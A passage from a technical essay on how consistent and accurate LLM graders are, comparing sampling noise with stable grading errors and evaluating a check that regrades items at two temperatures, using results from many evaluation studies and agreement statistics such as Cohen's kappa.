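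A much larger study of student essays supports this explanation. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 graders score 977 Portuguese-language essays, written as practice for Brazil's national exam, three times each at $T = 0.7$. Differences between repeated gradings accounted for 7.8% of the total variance, or a standard deviation of 43 points on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000. One step on any of the five criteria is 40 points. Because the essays ranged from weak to excellent, about 91% of the variation in an average grader's scores came from differences between essays that persisted across gradings.

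Sunkavalli also regraded 125 essays at temperature zero with 11 of the graders. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero removed all of the variance between runs for one grader and at least 38% for the others. Each grader's average score changed by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. This helps the two-temperature check, because a general shift in scores would create gaps unrelated to individual essays.

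The sycophancy study described earlier used a scale from −10 to +10, so its average standard deviation of 1.01 at $T = 1$ is about 5% of the full range. Yagubyan's 0.60 is about 7% of a nine-point range, and Sunkavalli's 43 points are about 4% of the range used there. The sycophancy study's figure is larger than Yagubyan's, but that does not mean its grader was noisier.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, the median standard deviation at $T = 0.5$ was zero, so at least half of the 30 items got the same score in all five runs, and a few very unstable items produced the average of 0.59. At $T = 1$ the median was 0.445, roughly what five scores give when four are identical and the fifth is one point away. The ranking of the items stayed steady across temperatures, but this is a fairly weak result. The items came from three well-separated levels: strongly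 sycophantic, neutral and strongly opposed to the user, so a grader could be off by several points and still put most of them in the right order.

Lowering the temperature makes some graders' scores much more consistent but has little effect on others. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score real questions and answers from a company chatbot ten times at temperatures of 0 and 1. The models scored each answer from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness. At temperature 0, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were clearly more consistent, and the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores nearly disappeared. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely improved, and Haiku's completeness scores varied more at temperature 0 than at 1.

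For graders like the last two, the low-temperature score would itself vary between runs, so a gap between temperatures would be hard to distinguish from a gap between two runs at temperature zero. However, Lau presents most results as charts, and the company's data are private, so nobody else can check the size of these effects. Lau also reports that badly formatted replies sometimes led to miscalculated or invalid scores, which may have added to the measured variation.

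### Which items vary most

Averages over many items can stay steady between runs even when many individual scores change. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* repeated its evaluation ten times and found that its overall measures of consistency hardly changed. This is expected if the noise is independent between items. For example, if each of 1,000 verdicts had a 14% chance of differing from the usual one for that item, the overall pass rate would have a standard deviation of only about one percentage point.

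The best-supported explanation for unstable items is that they are close to a boundary, which fits Tamba's safety items and Yagubyan's closely matched answers. Unstable scores can also be far apart. In Lau's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash at $T = 1$ gave most answers the same accuracy score every time, but switched between 0 and 1 on a few, without ever giving 0.5. In those cases the model was probably choosing between two readings of the answer.

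The evidence on subjective criteria is less consistent. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on several sets of texts and measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the factual consistency of news summaries, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. On preferences between chatbot conversations, the values were lower, at 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 in the same order. Qwen3-32B gave the same preference in all three runs for 61.3% of the conversations, so two of its runs differed, on average, on at least about 26% of them.

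Haldar and Hockenmaier also had the models rate summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. For the DeepSeek and Qwen models, fluency scores were by far the least repeatable, while coherence and factual consistency scores were much steadier. But if nearly all the summaries were fluent, alpha would be low for the same reason as Yagubyan's intraclass correlations, because there would be few real differences in fluency relative to the noise.

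Completeness was the least stable criterion in Lau's study, and relevance was usually the most stable. The prompt defined completeness as whether the answer fully covers the information needed, but didn't specify what information that is. This vagueness probably contributed to the instability by giving the grader more ways to reach a score, though Lau didn't test a more precise definition.

Yagubyan's tasks point in the same direction, with flip rates under 5% for knowledge questions and role play, and much higher ones for coding, writing and reasoning. The two graders had different weak spots, however:

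| Category | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 39% | 22% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 32% |
| Ethics | 0% | 27% |

Each of these categories contained only two or three tasks, and the differences between categories were not statistically significant. The table is therefore weak evidence that ethics questions, for example, need no second reading.

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested four graders at temperature zero on yes/no questions about 320 texts written by language models, including performance reviews and career statements. Each grader judged every text 90 times. Repeated verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average, and they agreed slightly more often on subjective questions, such as whether the tone was motivational, than on objective ones. For the career statements, agreement was 99.99% on subjective questions and 99.30% on objective ones.

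The likely reason is that the questions were easy to answer. The models had written the texts to follow the same instructions that the graders checked, so a text that was supposed to sound motivational usually did. People had also reviewed the questions beforehand, and the study excluded rating scales because they are ambiguous. Subjective criteria seem to make scores vary mainly when an item could reasonably be judged either way. Small models were less reliable on complicated questions. An 8-billion-parameter model's agreement dropped to 88.6% on one question that combined several conditions.

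Shergadwala's graders were far less consistent in their reasons than in their verdicts. When they checked whether a text stayed under a word limit, the most common word count appeared in only 19% of runs for performance reviews and 30% for career statements. The verdicts hardly changed, because counts of 185 and 192 both pass a 200-word limit. The same counting errors would probably have flipped many verdicts on a text of 199 words. Stable verdicts on texts far from the limit are therefore weak evidence of how the grader will behave near it.

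Rewording a grading prompt can also change the amount of noise. Yagubyan tested a second prompt with the same meaning on ten tasks, and flip rates changed by an average of 13.4 percentage points. The new prompt usually made the verdicts less stable, especially on tasks that were already borderline. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Anyone who edits a grading prompt should therefore measure the noise again.

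### Results from newer graders

Most of these measurements come from older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini and open models with 8 to 80 billion parameters. The best evidence on recent graders comes from *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI systems that research questions on the web and write reports. To choose a grader, the team had domain experts judge 20 reports against 402 requirements, such as stating a particular price. The team then ran 11 combinations of model, reasoning effort and temperature three times each.

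The table shows eight of the combinations. The two-run column follows from the published figures because, when three pass/fail verdicts are not unanimous, exactly two of the three possible pairs differ.

| Grader and reasoning effort | Temperature | Same verdict in all three runs | Two runs differ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | default | 94.5% | 3.7% | 84.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0 | 98.0% | 1.3% | 83.50% |
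| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 0 | 98.8% | 0.8% | 84.25% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | default | 91.3% | 5.8% | 81.43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 0 | 94.8% | 3.5% | 81.43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off | 0 | 97.0% | 2.0% | 78.61% |
| GPT-5.5, high | default | 95.3% | 3.1% | 79.35% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, off | 0 | 99.0% | 0.7% | 75.62% |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning effort, setting the temperature to zero cut the number of requirements with mixed verdicts from 22 to 8. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point, or about two requirements, too small a difference to show whether Google's warning about low temperatures applies to this task. At temperature zero, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was more consistent with reasoning off than on. Li and colleagues also found that their graders were less consistent when they reasoned first.

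These graders vary much less than the ones in the earlier studies, but newer models may be only part of the reason. Checking whether a report contains a specific fact leaves less room for interpretation than choosing between two good essays. The experts also wrote the requirements so that a grader could decide each one separately without looking anything up. Measuring how much the models have improved would require running old and new graders on the same items.

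Repeated grading reveals fewer of a grader's errors when its verdicts vary little between runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default temperature misjudged about 16% of the requirements, but two of its runs would disagree on fewer than 4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning varied least between runs and was also the least accurate grader in the comparison. Taking the majority verdict of three runs improved accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points in any combination, and Wang, Jin and colleagues decided to grade each report only once.

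The study measured agreement within each temperature setting but not between settings, so it doesn't show how many requirements a two-temperature check would have flagged. The team did have the verdicts needed to calculate this for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of the other available studies have the same gap.

Three runs per item are enough to compare graders over hundreds of items, but too few to show much about any single item. Even if an item gets the same verdict three times, its chance of a different verdict on the next run could be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. After ten identical verdicts the upper limit is 26%, and after 50 it is 6%. Studies with few repetitions therefore classify many slightly unstable items as perfectly stable.

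### What a gap of one point means

Suppose a grader's high-temperature scores for an essay have a standard deviation of 0.6, as in Yagubyan's study. One distribution that fits is a 7 in 64% of runs, and a 6 or an 8 in 18% each. A second essay has a standard deviation of 1.0, with a 7 in 40% of runs, a 6 or an 8 in about 23% each, and a 5 or a 9 in about 7% each. The greedy score is 7 for both. The probability of a gap of each size is then:

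| Standard deviation | Readings compared | Gap of at least 1 | Gap of at least 2 | Gap of at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Greedy and one high | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | Two high | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| 1.0 | Greedy and one high | 60% | 13% | 0% |
| 1.0 | Two high | 72% | 29% | 7% |

With this much noise, two readings of the same essay often differ by one point. Sending every essay with a one-point gap to human review would flag between a third and three quarters of these essays, even though the grader's typical score for each is clear. When both readings use the high temperature, a two-point gap is unusual for the first essay and fairly common for the second. On a scale from −10 to +10 or from 0 to 1,000, a one-point gap would mean even less.

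The standard deviation isn't enough to predict the gaps, however. A grader that gives an essay a 7 in 96% of runs and a 4 in the other 4% also has a standard deviation of about 0.6. Its scores rarely differ, but when they do, the gap is three points, which is larger than any gap the first essay in the table produces. To predict how many items the check will flag, a team should therefore grade a sample of its own items repeatedly and count the gaps of each size, instead of relying on an average standard deviation from someone else's study.

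## Errors that do not change with temperature, and which second readings reveal them

The two-temperature check misses most stable errors, because an error that raises both readings by the same amount disappears when we subtract one from the other.

### What cancels when one grader reads an item twice

We can write the score that grader $g$ gives item $i$ on run $r$ as a sum of four parts:

$$S_{gir} = Q_i + b_g + e_{gi} + \varepsilon_{gir}$$

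- $Q_i$ is the item's true quality, meaning the score it deserves.
- $b_g$ is the grader's offset, the amount by which it scores too high or too low on average across all items.
- $e_{gi}$ is the grader-by-item error, the further amount by which this grader overrates or underrates this item on every run.
- $\varepsilon_{gir}$ is sampling noise, which averages zero over many runs.

The offset and the grader-by-item error together make up the stable error. When both readings come from the same grader, the first three parts are the same in each, and only the noise is left in the difference:

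$$S_{low} - S_{high} = \varepsilon_{low} - \varepsilon_{high}$$

In the earlier example, a fluent answer deserves a 5 but gets a 9 on most runs and an 8 on a few. The stable error of four points could be one point of offset and three points of grader-by-item error. A grader with no stable error and the same noise would give the answer a 5 on most runs and a 4 on a few. For both graders, the gap between two readings is never more than 1.

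The cancellation is exact only if the grader's average score for the item is the same at both temperatures. The essay that gets a 7 under greedy decoding averages 6.65 at $T = 1$, so the change in temperature contributes 0.35 to the average difference. For the grader that writes comments before scoring, the greedy score is 8 and the average at $T = 1$ is 6.8, a shift of 1.2. A shift like this on a few items is useful because it shows that the greedy score isn't typical of the grader, but a shift of every score in the same direction widens the gaps even on items that have nothing wrong with them. In Sunkavalli's essay study, lowering the temperature barely changed the graders' averages, so shifts that affect every score may often be small.

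### How correlated errors shrink the gap

The second reading could also come from a different prompt or a different model, and then only part of the error cancels. Suppose the errors in each reading have variance $\sigma^2$ across items, and the two sets of errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the difference between the readings is

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_1 - S_2) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

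The table shows what happens when $\sigma$ is one point and the errors follow a normal distribution.

| Error correlation $\rho$ | Standard deviation of the difference | Gap of at least 1 | Gap of at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 48% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 32% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 2.5% | under 0.001% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | almost never | almost never |

The graders are equally inaccurate in every row, with about 5% of individual scores at least two points off. With a threshold of 2, the check sends 16% of items to humans when the errors are independent and almost none when the correlation is 0.9.

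For two readings by the same grader at the same settings, $\rho$ is the stable share of the error variance. If the stable errors have a variance of 0.9 and the noise 0.1, then $\rho$ is 0.9, and the formula gives a variance of 0.2 for the difference between the readings, twice the noise variance. The stable errors could be ten times as large without changing this result. In the two-temperature check, the greedy reading has almost no noise, so the variance of the difference is closer to 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 0.32.

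The formula covers variation around the average difference. Two graders with different offsets also differ by a constant, $b_1 - b_2$, on every item.

Even when the two scores differ, the gap helps find wrong scores only if items with noisy scores also tend to have larger stable errors. If the noise were equally large on every item and unrelated to the stable errors, the gap would contain no information about the error in the low-temperature score, and sending the items with the largest gaps to humans would be no better than picking items at random. A link between noise and stable error is plausible, since an ambiguous essay can both make a grader's scores vary and lead it to the wrong score. But the link has to be tested against human scores for each grader and task, because a grader can also give the same wrong score every time.

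### Five errors, and whether a gap should appear

If the answer key for an exam question lists the wrong option, a grader that follows the key will mark a correct answer wrong in both readings. The two scores can differ only if the grader sometimes overrules the key. If it follows the key in the greedy run and in 90% of high-temperature runs, the check flags 10% of the affected answers. That may be enough in a large class, because a human who reviews one of 200 correct answers can find the error in the key and correct the scores of the other 199.

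In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave graders wrong answer keys. The benchmark contains plans in which an AI agent calls a series of software tools, and a program scores each plan by fixed rules. The study measures how closely a grader's scores match the program's, with 100% meaning a perfect match. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.4% on medium tasks and 78.9% on hard ones with the correct key, and exactly the same with a key from an unrelated task. It did better without any key, at 92.1% and 84.6%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the grader anchors on whatever key it receives. That is hard to reconcile with the figures, since a grader that followed an unrelated key would probably have failed nearly every correct plan. With the wrong key, another grader, QwQ-32B, scored within 0.2 points of its result without a key, so it seems to have largely ignored the wrong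 one. A grader that ignores the key also produces no gap between temperatures, but it doesn't make the error.

A preference for long answers should produce no gap between the two scores, because a grader that adds a point to every answer over 500 words does so at both temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* suggests that this preference has become weak in pairwise comparisons. For all 21 graders, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. These correlations are surprisingly small, though, since chance alone would usually produce about 0.01 to 0.02 across MT-Bench's 2,391 pairs, even for a grader with no preference. The study also used a single prompt and warns against assuming that the result holds for other rubrics.

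Comparing two scores can reveal that a grader has misread the rubric only if the misreading varies between runs. Suppose the rubric says to deduct one point if an essay lacks sources, but the grader deducts one point for each unsupported claim. If it does this on every run, the two scores will not differ because of it. If the wording is ambiguous enough that some runs deduct one point and others deduct four, the scores will often differ by three. The check is better at finding ambiguous instructions than instructions that a grader consistently gets wrong.

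Verma and colleagues found a consistent error in their own prompt. When graders had no key, the prompt told them to start from full marks, and they gave weak plans too much credit. Starting from half marks raised the average match with the program from 70.6% to 76.2% for plans by the weakest model, but by only 0.4 points for plans by Llama-3.3-70B. Grading the weak plans again at another temperature would have used the same starting point, so most of the excess credit would probably have remained.

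Whether the check will catch a fluent false claim is harder to predict. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), Song, Zheng and Xu describe a pitch deck for a company planning to sell after-school tutoring in China. The deck projected revenue of $50 million a year, although a 2021 policy had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind. Graders from three companies all gave it more than 9 out of 10. If a grader never mentions the policy, its two scores will agree. If it writes its reasoning before scoring, it might mention the policy in a few high-temperature runs and give a much lower score, and the check could then flag the deck.

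Two of the three models could find the problem when Song and colleagues told the graders to list relevant knowledge about the subject, consider their likely biases and write a rubric for the task before scoring. Claude 4.5 Opus lowered its score from 9.3 to 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave the deck 3.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its score of 9.9.

A model that gives a proof undeserved marks will usually give it the same marks again. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four models grade 224 high-school students' solutions to 14 mathematics problems, using the same step-by-step rubrics as expert markers. The best grader, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert's mark on 37.9% of solutions and was at least two points off on 26.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was at least two points off on 48.7%. Vague rubrics don't explain these errors, because a second human marker never differed from the first by two points or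 more in a sample of 50.

The team examined the 64 solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off. In 26 cases, the grader misjudged how serious an error was, often giving partial credit for reasoning that the student hadn't supplied. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing sufficient condition. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting.

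Having several model runs vote on the mark barely helped. Exact matches rose from 37.7% to 38.8%, but marks at least two points off also rose, from 28.7% to 31.2%. So sampling noise explains little of the error. Some runs may still have given the correct mark, though. If 80% of runs give a flawed proof 5 marks and 20% give it the correct 3, voting returns the wrong mark almost every time, while a two-temperature check with a threshold of 2 flags the proof 20% of the time. We can't tell from the voted marks that Mao and colleagues report how many proofs were like this.

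### How much of the error is stable

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) measured grader offsets directly. Five models each answered the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times, and all five graded every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers split the variance of the scores into differences between questions, differences between a model's answers to the same question, grader offsets and a residual. They measured each offset from the average of the five graders, so an error that all five share counts as part of the answer's quality.

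The study's appendix says that the offsets contribute roughly two orders of magnitude more variance than the residual. This comparison is about the average score on a whole benchmark. When one randomly chosen grader scores one answer to each of $n$ questions, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{S}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{question} + \sigma^2_{answer} + \sigma^2_{residual}}{n} + \sigma^2_{offset}$$

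More questions reduce every term except the last, because the grader has the same offset on all of them. The MT-Bench figures show how much this matters:

| Model that wrote the answers | Offset variance | Residual variance, one score | Residual variance, average of 80 | Offset variance divided by residual variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.947 | 1.486 | 0.0186 | 51 |
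| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.503 | 1.130 | 0.0141 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.339 | 0.564 | 0.0071 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.0083 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.427 | 0.830 | 0.0104 | 41 |

For a single score, the residual is larger than the offset in every row. On MindEval, a second benchmark of simulated mental-health support conversations, the offset is larger for four of the five models. The two-temperature check compares single scores, so it would be wrong to conclude from the study that sampling noise is a hundredth of the error in each score.

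Besides sampling noise, the residual includes grader-by-item error, such as when a grader scores poems strictly and code leniently. The MT-Bench graders ran at temperature 0 or the closest setting their providers offered, so most of the residual is probably this kind of error. Because this error is stable, it cancels in the gap between the two temperatures' scores, just as the offset does.

Zhu and colleagues argue that a higher temperature would increase the residual and leave the offsets roughly unchanged. They didn't test this, but Sunkavalli's small changes in average scores support it. Zhu and colleagues did test whether more grading by the same model would help. A randomly chosen grader disagreed with the full panel about which model was best in 49% to 51% of trials, even as the number of gradings per question rose from 5 to 50. When the five graders were rotated, disagreement fell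 from 20% to 0.2% over the same range. These comparisons used the panel average as the standard, so they show that rotation recovers the panel's ranking, which may itself be wrong.

Song and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade 100 texts by each of 32 models at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, giving 105,600 gradings. They describe agreement between the graders as remarkably stable across temperatures and conclude that sampling noise doesn't explain the disagreements. Even at temperature 0, the correlation between two graders' scores for individual texts rarely exceeded 0.80.

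Another of the study's results weakens the claim of stability. In a comparison of two types of prompt, the average correlation between graders using the ordinary prompt was 0.70 at $T = 0$, 0.66 at $T = 0.3$ and 0.52 at $T = 1$. If sampling noise was independent and equally large for each grader, the fall from 0.70 to 0.52 means that it added about 35% to the variance of their scores. Temperature did matter here, but the graders already disagreed a good deal at $T = 0$, when there was almost no sampling noise.

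This experiment compares different models at the same temperature, so it doesn't measure the gap between one model's scores at two temperatures. It also has no human scores, so it can't show which was right when two graders disagreed.

Verma and colleagues compared the same grader at three temperatures. Qwen3-32B's average match with the program varied by at most 0.6 percentage points across temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 at any level of difficulty, with or without a key. When GPT-OSS-120B graded another model's plans, its average match varied by at most 0.25 points. This is good evidence that changing the temperature doesn't correct a grader's errors on average. It is weaker evidence about gaps between individual verdicts at different temperatures, because those can cancel out in an average.

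The clearest evidence of repeatable errors comes from graders that prefer an answer because of its position. *Reliability without Validity* ran all its graders at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement (0.992, where 1 is perfect) and also the strongest position preference. When shown each pair in both orders, it chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased grader. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a self-agreement of 0.988 and chose its favoured position about 62% of the time.

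The same Qwen model picked the correct answer on only 64.5% of items in JudgeBench, a harder set of pairs in which one answer is objectively better and guessing would be right half the time. A team that judged graders only by how often they repeated their verdicts would have ranked it as one of the most reliable in the study.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the same pattern with numerical scores, which are closer to what the two-temperature check compares. Nine people and two small, locally run models each scored the same 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2, a very small language model, had written the answers, so many were probably poor.

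| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average standard deviation of repeated scores | 0.28 points | 0.40 points |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount above the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Correlation with the human scores | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Llama-3-8B was the more consistent but less accurate grader. Its typical error was about a hundred times as large as the variation between its repeated scores. Much of the error was an offset of 23 points, which a team could subtract after comparing a sample of its scores with human ones. But the low correlation between its scores and the human ones shows that large grader-by-item errors would remain. On mathematics questions, the correlation was only 0.03.

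Tiwari doesn't give the graders' temperature. If it was low, a higher one would produce more variation than the table shows, but it would take far more variation to bring the gaps close to the size of the errors.

### What other second readings can reveal

A second reading can reveal an error only if it changes something that the error depends on.

| Second reading | Errors it can reveal | Errors it usually misses |
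|---|---|---|
| Same grader at a higher temperature | Scores that are close to a tie or split between two interpretations | Any error the grader makes on every run |
| More draws from the same grader | The same errors, with a better chance of finding rare scores | The same stable errors |
| Same grader with a reworded prompt | Errors caused by the wording or by knowledge the first prompt didn't bring out | Errors the model makes under either wording |
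| Same grader with the two answers swapped | A preference for the first or second position | Errors that have nothing to do with position |
| Same grader without the answer key | A wrong key that the grader followed | Errors that don't come from the key |
| A model from another family | One model's offset and its errors on particular items | Errors that both models make |

As the earlier calculations showed, more draws from the same grader only measure sampling noise more sensitively. The results above on voting and single graders suggest that extra draws do little about stable errors, however many a team runs.

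#### Rewording the prompt

A new prompt can change the part of the grader-by-item error that comes from the instructions. On the tutoring pitch deck, Claude's scores under the two prompts differed by 2.8 points, which exceeds a threshold of 2. Gemini's two scores were identical, so the new prompt would not have exposed its error.

Prompts can have a much larger effect than temperature. Verma and colleagues compared a structured prompt, which asks for a separate score on each criterion, with a free-form one. For Qwen3-32B with an answer key, the structured prompt improved agreement with the program by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points, around ten times the largest difference between temperatures. With another grader and another model's plans, the structured prompt was 3.9 points better on easy tasks and 2.4 points better on medium ones, but 0.8 points worse on hard ones, so a team can't assume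 that a second prompt will be better than the first.

The second prompt can be useful for escalation even if it grades no better than the first, since the human's score replaces both. When Mao and colleagues tried a prompt with an explicit verification step, the share of marks at least two points off rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. This is a net increase of about 14 solutions out of 224, so the prompt clearly changed some marks. But the overall error rates don't show whether gaps between the two prompts' marks would pick out the solutions that the first prompt got wrong.

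Rewording can also create gaps where neither score is clearly wrong. When Song and colleagues let each of three graders write its own rubric, the correlation between their scores fell to 0.22 for texts by DeepSeek-R1 and 0.25 for texts by Qwen3-235B. Giving the graders the same five headings, such as content and style, raised it to 0.54 and 0.70, even though each grader still wrote its own criteria under the headings. Song and colleagues interpret the low agreement as a sign that knowledge-based rubrics lead to deeper evaluation. Without human scores, it could equally mean that the rubrics measured different things. A check based on score gaps is therefore safer if it changes the wording of the instructions but keeps the criteria the same.

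#### Swapping the answers

In pairwise grading, swapping the order of the two answers directly tests for a position preference. A grader that always picks the first answer will favor the same answer at any temperature, and its verdict will change only when the order is swapped.

*Reliability without Validity* measured how often 16 graders changed their verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. The rate rose from 13% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B, but it fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The graders ran at temperature 0, and most repeated their verdicts very consistently, so a second reading in the original order would have missed many of the items whose verdicts changed with the swap.

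The test doesn't apply to a grader that scores one essay at a time. For such a grader, a team could reorder the criteria or any example essays in the prompt. This would test for a different kind of order effect, and the team would have to check whether its grader has one.

#### Removing the answer key

Grading an answer once with the key and once without it should reveal a wrong key whenever the grader can solve the problem itself, because the grader would pass a correct answer without a key and fail it with the wrong one. On problems the grader can't solve, its score without a key is unreliable, and the gaps between the two scores will include many false alarms. In the study by Verma and colleagues, graders' average agreement with the program fell about 1.5 times as fast from easy to hard tasks without a key as with one, so this test suits easy questions best.

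#### Using another model family

A different model has its own offset and its own grader-by-item errors, so using one for the second reading is the widest test in the table. Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers an average of 8.02, which tied it for first place in its own ranking, although the panel ranked it last. GPT-5.2 gave the same answers an average of 6.09. The two graders almost agreed about Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, with averages of 7.96 and 7.91, so a general difference in leniency can't explain the gap.

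Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen grader favours its own writing. But the grader gave all five models averages between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may instead be poor at telling good answers from bad ones. Either error would be stable, so a second Qwen reading would repeat it, while a GPT-5.2 reading would expose it.

Comparing two graders is harder when one tends to score higher than the other. On average, Gemini 3 Flash scored Claude's answers 1.71 points higher than GPT-5.2 did, so a 1-point disagreement threshold would send a large share of them to humans even if the two graders ranked every answer identically. In Song and colleagues' experiment with knowledge-based prompts, Gemini gave an average score of 9.0, Claude 7.1 and GPT-5.1 6.9. The three scores were more than two points apart on 78% of texts.

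Subtracting the average difference between two graders removes much of this problem, but the difference can depend on the task and on who wrote the text. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.71 points above GPT-5.2 on Claude's answers but only 1.04 points above it on GPT-5.2's own. Gemini was also the most lenient of the five graders on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval. A team would need to estimate the difference from a sample of its own items, and again after changing the task or either grader model.

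Two families can also share errors, which a high $\rho$ in the formula represents. All three graders overrated the tutoring pitch deck under the ordinary prompt, so comparing any two of them with a threshold of 2 would not have flagged it. In Tiwari's study, the two local graders' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than either grader's did with the human scores. The two graders seem to have responded to some of the same features of the answers, and those were not the features people valued.

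On hard tool-calling tasks without an answer key, Verma and colleagues found that six graders, from 20-billion-parameter models to leading commercial ones, came within about four percentage points of each other for each model whose plans they graded. Averaging all six gave a match of 79.5%, slightly below the best single grader's 79.8%. If their errors had been largely independent, the average should have done clearly better. The prompt probably caused some of the shared error by telling every grader to start from full marks, so a second model given the same flawed prompt is a weaker test than it appears.

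Song and colleagues also found that graders agreed less about texts from better models. Across the 32 models, the correlation between average quality and agreement was −0.51. They attribute this to graders relying on surface features, which separate bad texts from mediocre ones but not good texts from excellent ones. The drop in agreement may partly have a simpler explanation. If a model's texts are all good, their true scores differ little, so the same amount of error lowers the correlation between graders' scores more.

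### The case for changing the temperature

Any second reading takes at least one more request, so changing the temperature saves few requests, if any, but it requires much less preparation. The team keeps its prompt, provider and scale, and doesn't have to estimate an offset between models. Schools and companies that can't send confidential texts to a second provider can still use this method if their current model accepts a temperature setting.

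A gap between one grader's scores at two temperatures is easier to interpret than a gap between two graders' scores. If graders from different model families give an essay 8 and 5, the first may be more lenient in general, either may have misjudged this essay, or one of the scores may be due to chance in sampling. If one grader gives the essay 8 at a low temperature and 5 at a high one, the cause can't be its general leniency or harshness, or any error it makes at both temperatures. The gap comes from random sampling or from the temperature itself, and a few more samples at each setting will show which. Changing the model and the temperature together would lose this advantage.

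Sampling noise is a problem even when it doesn't indicate a stable error. A student whose essay could get a 3 or a 7 from the same grader can reasonably complain, whichever score is right. Repeated draws at one high temperature also isolate the noise, but they don't give the team a low-temperature score to report.

A team that can afford three readings can separate the two kinds of disagreement by adding another model family to the temperature pair. Suppose it has already corrected the second model's scores for the difference in offset:

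| Low temperature | High temperature | Second model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 5 | At least one model has a stable error on this item |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | The first grader's score is noisy |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | The first grader's score is noisy, and its low-temperature score may be wrong |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | The score is right, or both models make the same error |

The two-temperature check alone would miss the essay in the first row, where the models' scores differ by four points. The three readings cannot distinguish between the two possibilities in the last row, so only a human score for that essay, or for a sample of similar essays, would reveal a shared error.

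## Comparison with agreement between human annotators

Human scores can expose errors that two models share, but human markers also disagree with each other. Researchers use several statistics to measure how closely markers agree, and a team can calculate the same statistics for one LLM grader's scores at two temperatures. High agreement between those scores is much weaker evidence of accuracy than high agreement between humans, because both sets contain the grader's stable errors.

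### What the agreement statistics correct for

Percent agreement is the share of items that get the same score from both raters. It doesn't correct for agreement by chance, and a one-point difference lowers it as much as a five-point one.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, a comparison of 54 models as graders, give the standard formula:

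$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned scores at random, in their own observed proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose a grader reads 1,000 answers at two temperatures, passes 90% of them each time, and gives the same verdict on 95%:

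| | High reading passes | High reading fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reading passes | 875 | 25 | 900 |
| Low reading fails | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Two unrelated readings with these pass rates would both pass 81% of the answers and both fail 1%, so chance agreement is

$$P_e = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

and kappa is $(0.95 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.72$. Kappa is well below 0.95 because the readings agree less about failures. Of the 100 answers that fail at the low temperature, 25 pass at the high one.

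Weighted kappa also takes the size of each disagreement into account. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}$$

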